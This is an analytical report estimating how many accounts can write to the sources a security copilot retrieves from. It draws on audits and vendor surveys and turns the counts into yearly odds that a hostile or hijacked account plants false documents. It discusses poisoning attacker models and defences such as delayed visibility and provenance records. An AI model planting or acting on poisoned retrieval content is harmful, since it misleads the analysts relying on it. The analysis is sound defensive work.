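Nobody appears to have published a count of the effective writers to a security copilot's sources. Researchers who study poisoned documents usually assume the attacker already has access. Tran and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as someone who can insert documents into a collection but cannot read or delete what is already there. Mohanty and colleagues note that FAISS, a vector search library, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker supply between 0.1 and 5% of newly arriving documents. Those documents could come from one person or from fifty, so the percentage does not show how many people can write to the collection.

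An organisation can count its own writers by building a graph of its permissions. A general estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, such as audits of file-sharing sites and surveys of unused accounts. Little of this evidence concerns SOCs, and most of it doesn't measure the number of writers.

### Two audits of American government agencies

The nearest official figures come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 medical centres. VA OIG's *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025) reports that the department's main Microsoft system had over 200,000 SharePoint sites in July 2024, with over 142,000 administrators. The department's inspector general began the review after an employee complained that anyone on the internal network could find colleagues' confidential documents, and confirmed that this was true.

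Site administrators can edit whatever is on their sites. If the figure counts each person once, which the review doesn't specify, a copilot that searched all these sites would have had at least 142,000 people able to write to its sources, not counting ordinary members. One administrator told VA OIG that monitoring the roughly 800 SharePoint pages at a single facility was impossible, and other departments could create pages without the administrators' knowledge. The department has since made its Teams and SharePoint sites private by default.

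In the second audit, *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed 18,353 SharePoint sites at the IRS, the US tax authority. The IRS had no record of how 8,613 of them (47%) controlled access. TIGTA then examined the 479 authorised users of three sites, about 160 per site. The IRS could not justify the access of 415 of them, or show who had granted it and when.

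Three sites are a small sample, and TIGTA did not choose them at random. The 479 people may include some who could only read. But ordinary members of a SharePoint team site can edit by default, so many of the 479 may well have had write access. In a wider sample of 20 sites, nine had an administrator from outside the business unit responsible for the site. These administrators have full control of the content but may not know who has joined or left the team.

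Excess access can also last a long time. IDM's *WA Local Governments Lag on Cyber, Audit Warns* (2026) describes an official audit of 68 local governments in Western Australia. The auditors found more weaknesses in access management than in any other area, with 78 findings at 36 of the local governments. Across all areas, 60% of the control weaknesses they identified in 2025 were left over from earlier years.

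### Folders that all employees can open

Most of the other figures come from companies that sell remedies for the problems they measure. Varonis, which sells software for finding and securing exposed data, scanned nearly 10 billion files and other cloud resources at 1,000 organisations for its *2025 State of Data Security Report*. On average, each organisation had more than 25,000 folders with sensitive data that all employees could open. The trade magazine 24x7 reports another Varonis figure, an average of over 48,000 such folders at 98 healthcare and pharmaceutical organisations.

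Varonis doesn't explain how it chose the 1,000 organisations, and it gives averages without medians, so a few very large companies may account for much of the total. More importantly, the figures measure read access, so they don't establish that all employees could edit 25,000 folders.

They are still useful because the write surface includes everyone who can edit any source the copilot searches, so a single open folder can add all employees. If only one in a thousand of these folders also let all employees edit, there would be 25 such folders, and searching any of them would expose a copilot to text written by anyone on staff. That share seems plausible because SharePoint lets all staff edit a public group's site by default, but the survey did not measure it.

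One of Varonis' figures comes closer to counting the people who can write to a source. In Salesforce, where many companies keep support cases, 11% of users could grant permissions and install custom applications. Among 1,000 users, that is 110 people who could presumably give themselves or others the right to change records. The figure covers only Salesforce, but 110 is a lot of people to have what sound like administrator permissions.

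### Old accounts and machine identities

Veza (2025), which sells access-management software, analysed accounts at large companies and public bodies and classified 38% as dormant, meaning they had shown no activity for at least 90 days (Help Net Security, *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*). It found that 8% of accounts had no owner in the personnel records, but doesn't say how far the two groups overlap. About 78,000 former employees, 3% of users, still had working credentials.

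Estimates of dormant accounts vary widely between surveys. An earlier Veza report put the share at 14.7% of users, according to BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge*. The increase to 38% could reflect a real change, a different set of customers or a different definition. Lepide's *The State of Identity and Data Security 2026* (2026) found 5,910 inactive accounts, but at only ten organisations. Varonis reports an average of 15,000 accounts of former staff and contractors per organisation, which cannot apply to a company with 4,000 employees.

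A former employee who can still sign in adds a person to the set of effective writers, but a current employee's dormant account does not, because that employee is already in the set. Both kinds of account also give an intruder another way in, and their owners are unlikely to notice strange activity.

Estimates disagree even more about machine identities, the accounts that programs use. Veza counts 17 for every human user, while Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives a ratio of 109 to 1. For a company with 4,000 staff, those ratios would mean 68,000 or 436,000 machine identities. Veza counted identities in its own data, whereas Palo Alto Networks, which also sells identity security products, surveyed more than 2,900 decision-makers, whose answers are probably partly guesses. Another vendor, Permiso Security, surveyed 512 organisations and found that only 46% had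 comprehensive visibility of all their identities.

Neither ratio measures how many programs can edit a copilot's sources. Veza's definition includes certificates, API keys and tokens, and most of these probably have nothing to do with a wiki. Help Net Security also reports that 2,188 machine identities, about 0.01% of them, controlled 80% of the cloud resources in Veza's data. A company learns more from a list of the few programs that can write to its indexed sources than from a count of all its machine identities.

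### Estimates for three kinds of copilot

The ranges below are estimates for a company with 4,000 staff and ten security analysts. They combine the survey figures with assumptions and leave out anonymous outsiders who write through intake channels.

A copilot that searches only uploaded files has perhaps 20 to 50 effective writers. These are the ten analysts who upload the files, perhaps 5 to 20 colleagues who maintain the originals, and another 5 to 20 administrators and help-desk workers who can take over an analyst's account. The estimate depends mainly on where the files come from. If an analyst uploads a page from a wiki that 1,800 people can edit, any of them could have written part of it.

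Suppose a copilot searches a curated index. 15 people edit its sources, and 10 administrators can take over their accounts or change the groups. Between one and fifteen programs also write to the sources, and 16 people can write through each program, as in the invented playbook-sync example. If nobody is counted twice, the total is roughly 40 to 270 people, depending mostly on the number of programs. The average of 160 users on the three IRS sites falls within this range, but it is weak support because some of those users may have had only read access.

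**A copilot that searches the whole workplace** might draw on sources that 2,000 to 6,000 accounts can edit. At the low end, half of the 4,000 staff can edit something it searches, no searched place lets all staff edit, and the copilot ignores files that colleagues share individually. The high end includes all 4,000 staff, 350 accounts with no known owner (in line with Veza's 8%), and 1,650 guests and suppliers' employees with edit rights. The one-half share and the 1,650 are guesses.

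| What the copilot searches | Estimated effective writers | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files only | 20 to 50 | Few people can edit the originals |
| A curated index | 40 to 270 | Few programs write to the sources |
| The whole workplace | 2,000 to 6,000 | Whether all staff can edit any searched place |

In the last case, the minimum doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 if all staff can edit one searched folder, or if any employee can share a file with an analyst and the copilot then retrieves it. Microsoft's item-level report can help an administrator find such folders.

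A company that does its own count instead of relying on these estimates should expect some accounts to have control through several layers of nested groups. In Lepide's assessments, up to 83% of privileged accounts had received their administrative rights through nested groups.

### From the number of accounts to a yearly risk

Let p be the chance that a given account is hostile or hijacked at some point in a year, and N the number of accounts that can write. An account stays harmless with a chance of 1 − p. If the accounts are independent, all N stay harmless with a chance of (1 − p)^N, so

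P(at least one hostile or hijacked account) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this to the totals for the example company with 4,000 staff. The middle column uses an illustrative p of 0.1%, or one account in a thousand per year.

| Accounts that can write | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 75 | 0.7% | 7% | 14% |
| 600 | 6% | 45% | 70% |
| 1,800 | 16% | 83% | 97% |
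| 4,000 | 33% | 98% | More than 99.9% |

If each account has a 0.1% chance of going bad, reducing the number of accounts from 4,000 to 1,800 lowers the chance that at least one goes bad from 98% to 83%. Going from 600 to 75 lowers it from 45% to 7%. A company that stops after its first large closure may therefore have removed more than half of the accounts but reduced the risk only a little. If each account's chance is 0.01%, the first closure already halves the risk.

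The formula gives the chance that someone with bad intentions can write to the sources. The chance that this person plants a false document is lower, because most intruders have other goals. In Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), 510 organisations described an identity attack they had failed to stop. Data theft and ransomware were the most common consequences, each affecting nearly half of them. Sabotage affected 30%, but the survey results don't show whether any of it involved changing documents.

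### How likely one account is to be hijacked

The same survey offers a rough basis for estimating p. Of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, 70.9% reported at least one identity-related breach at their organisation in the past year. Sophos, which sells services that detect identity attacks, commissioned the survey from an independent firm.

If every organisation had 1,000 accounts, solving 1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.709 would give a p of about 0.12%. With 250 accounts, p would be 0.49%, and with 3,000 it would be 0.04%. The result depends heavily on the number of accounts per organisation, which the survey does not provide.

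Other surveys lead to quite different values, even if we keep the 1,000 accounts:

- Nine out of ten organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey reported a successful identity-related breach, which gives a p of about 0.23%.
- Netwrix, another security vendor, surveyed people at 1,889 organisations. Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness* reports a yearly breach rate of 43% where AI had greatly increased the number of identities needing access, and 11% where it had not materially changed access. These rates give about 0.06% and 0.01%.
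- Most of the organisations with a breach in the Sophos survey said they had stopped their most significant attack before it did damage. Only 10.2% of all respondents had failed to stop it, which gives about 0.01%.

A reasonable working range for p is therefore 0.01% to 0.2%, which includes the illustrative 0.1%. The respondents may have understood "breach" differently, and one breach can involve several accounts or only a machine's credential. An attacker stopped before stealing anything could still have had time to edit a wiki page, so the lowest values may be too low for this purpose.

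Most of this risk seems to come from hijacked accounts rather than hostile employees. Of the 510 organisations that failed to stop their worst attack, 26.7% said that an employee had deliberately enabled it. That is about 136 of the 5,000 respondents, or 2.7%. Assuming 1,000 accounts per organisation, p is only 0.003% per account. The survey would miss employees who already had edit rights and so needed no identity attack.

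Across the full range of p, the yearly chance of at least one bad account is 0.2 to 10% for uploaded files, 0.4 to 42% for a curated index, and 18% to almost 100% for the whole workplace. The lowest value for the whole workplace is above the highest value for uploaded files. The range for a curated index overlaps with both, so a company that relies on such an index needs to know its own N.

### Accounts do not fail independently

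The formula assumes that accounts are compromised independently, but one phishing campaign can reach the whole staff on the same morning, and one intruder with a powerful role can take over many accounts. If all 600 accounts in the table were always compromised together, the chance of at least one being compromised would be 0.1% instead of 45%, but the intruder would then have all 600. Whether or not the accounts are independent, this chance can't exceed N × p, which is 60% for 600 accounts at a p of 0.1%.

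The Sophos survey suggests that breaches are concentrated in some organisations. Affected organisations had 3.1 breaches on average, or about 2.2 per organisation across the whole survey. If breaches struck organisations of equal size at random, about 11% would have had none. In the survey, 22.6% reported none, and another 6.4% did not know whether they had had any. Size explains some of the difference, because larger organisations have more accounts, but some organisations are probably also easier to break into.

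This matters when a company applies an average p to itself. Suppose p is 0.02% at half of all companies and 0.18% at the other half, for an average of 0.1%. With 600 writers, the better-protected companies have a risk of 11% and the others 66%. Using the average p in the formula would give 45%, which is wrong for both groups. The same applies to accounts within a company. In Veza's data, 13% of users had no second sign-in step, which presumably makes their accounts easier to hijack.

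### Whether a head count misleads

The number of people with edit rights may overstate the risk, because most people who can edit an important page don't know it matters. A payroll clerk who can edit 10,000 pages will not know which one contains the instructions for handling failed sign-ins. Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit, is a loose comparison. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) finds that even editors who visit many groups of related articles often concentrate their contributions on a few. Staff probably do the same, so far fewer people change the SOC's pages than could.

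Wikis also usually record which account changed a page and when, so an employee who inserts a false step under her own name risks her job. This is a good reason to expect little deliberate sabotage by staff.

Tracing edits to named accounts protects much less against a hijacked account, because the edits carry an innocent colleague's name. The intruder inherits all the owner's edit rights, and usually the rights to read and search as well, so they can find the pages that matter without help. From an analyst's account, they can also ask Security Copilot a question and read the titles of the documents behind the answer. This makes them stronger than the attacker Tran and colleagues describe, who can insert documents but cannot read the collection.

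Veza counted an average of 96,000 permissions per worker, accumulated through old roles, temporary grants and group memberships. The figure covers permissions of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many documents a worker can change. BetaNews reports that 34% of the permissions in Veza's earlier study included the ability to delete data. People who can delete a document can often edit it too, so that share is a rare, though indirect, indication of write access.

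Traces help only if the organisation keeps them and somebody looks at them in time. At the IRS, the SharePoint audit logs were off until October 2024, almost three years after the move to the new system began. Investigators of one incident in Western Australia could not complete a forensic review because the agency had not kept enough logs, according to iTnews' *Poor WA gov M365 security led to $71k theft*. In the Sophos survey, only 24% of organisations monitored continually for unusual sign-ins, and about half checked every three months or less often, while a copilot can use a page the same day it is changed.

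Holding back new text until someone has checked it would make the traces more useful. Xu and colleagues tested a system that shows new documents immediately but hides them again if verification has not finished by a deadline. When the verification program had a backlog, the deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. The system also records where each document came from, so an administrator who discovers a hijacked account can withdraw everything from that source at once. But a record of origin cannot expose false text by itself. Xu and colleagues cite the RAGShield study, in which a defence based only on origin worked no better than no defence against an insider with valid credentials.

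To account for the objection, we can add a factor q to the formula, the chance that a hostile or hijacked account changes a page that matters. Suppose q is 50% for the 15 intended editors, who know the important pages well, and only 1% for the other 3,985 staff. With a p of 0.1%, the editors' accounts would cause an average of 0.0075 harmful edits a year, and the other accounts 0.04. The other staff's accounts would still make up about 84% of the risk.

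The two groups would contribute equally if q were about 0.19% for the other staff, or roughly one hijacked account in 530. If q were lower, the company would gain more from protecting its 15 editors than from removing everyone else's edit rights. No survey has measured q, and it may rise as more intruders learn that companies take advice from copilots.
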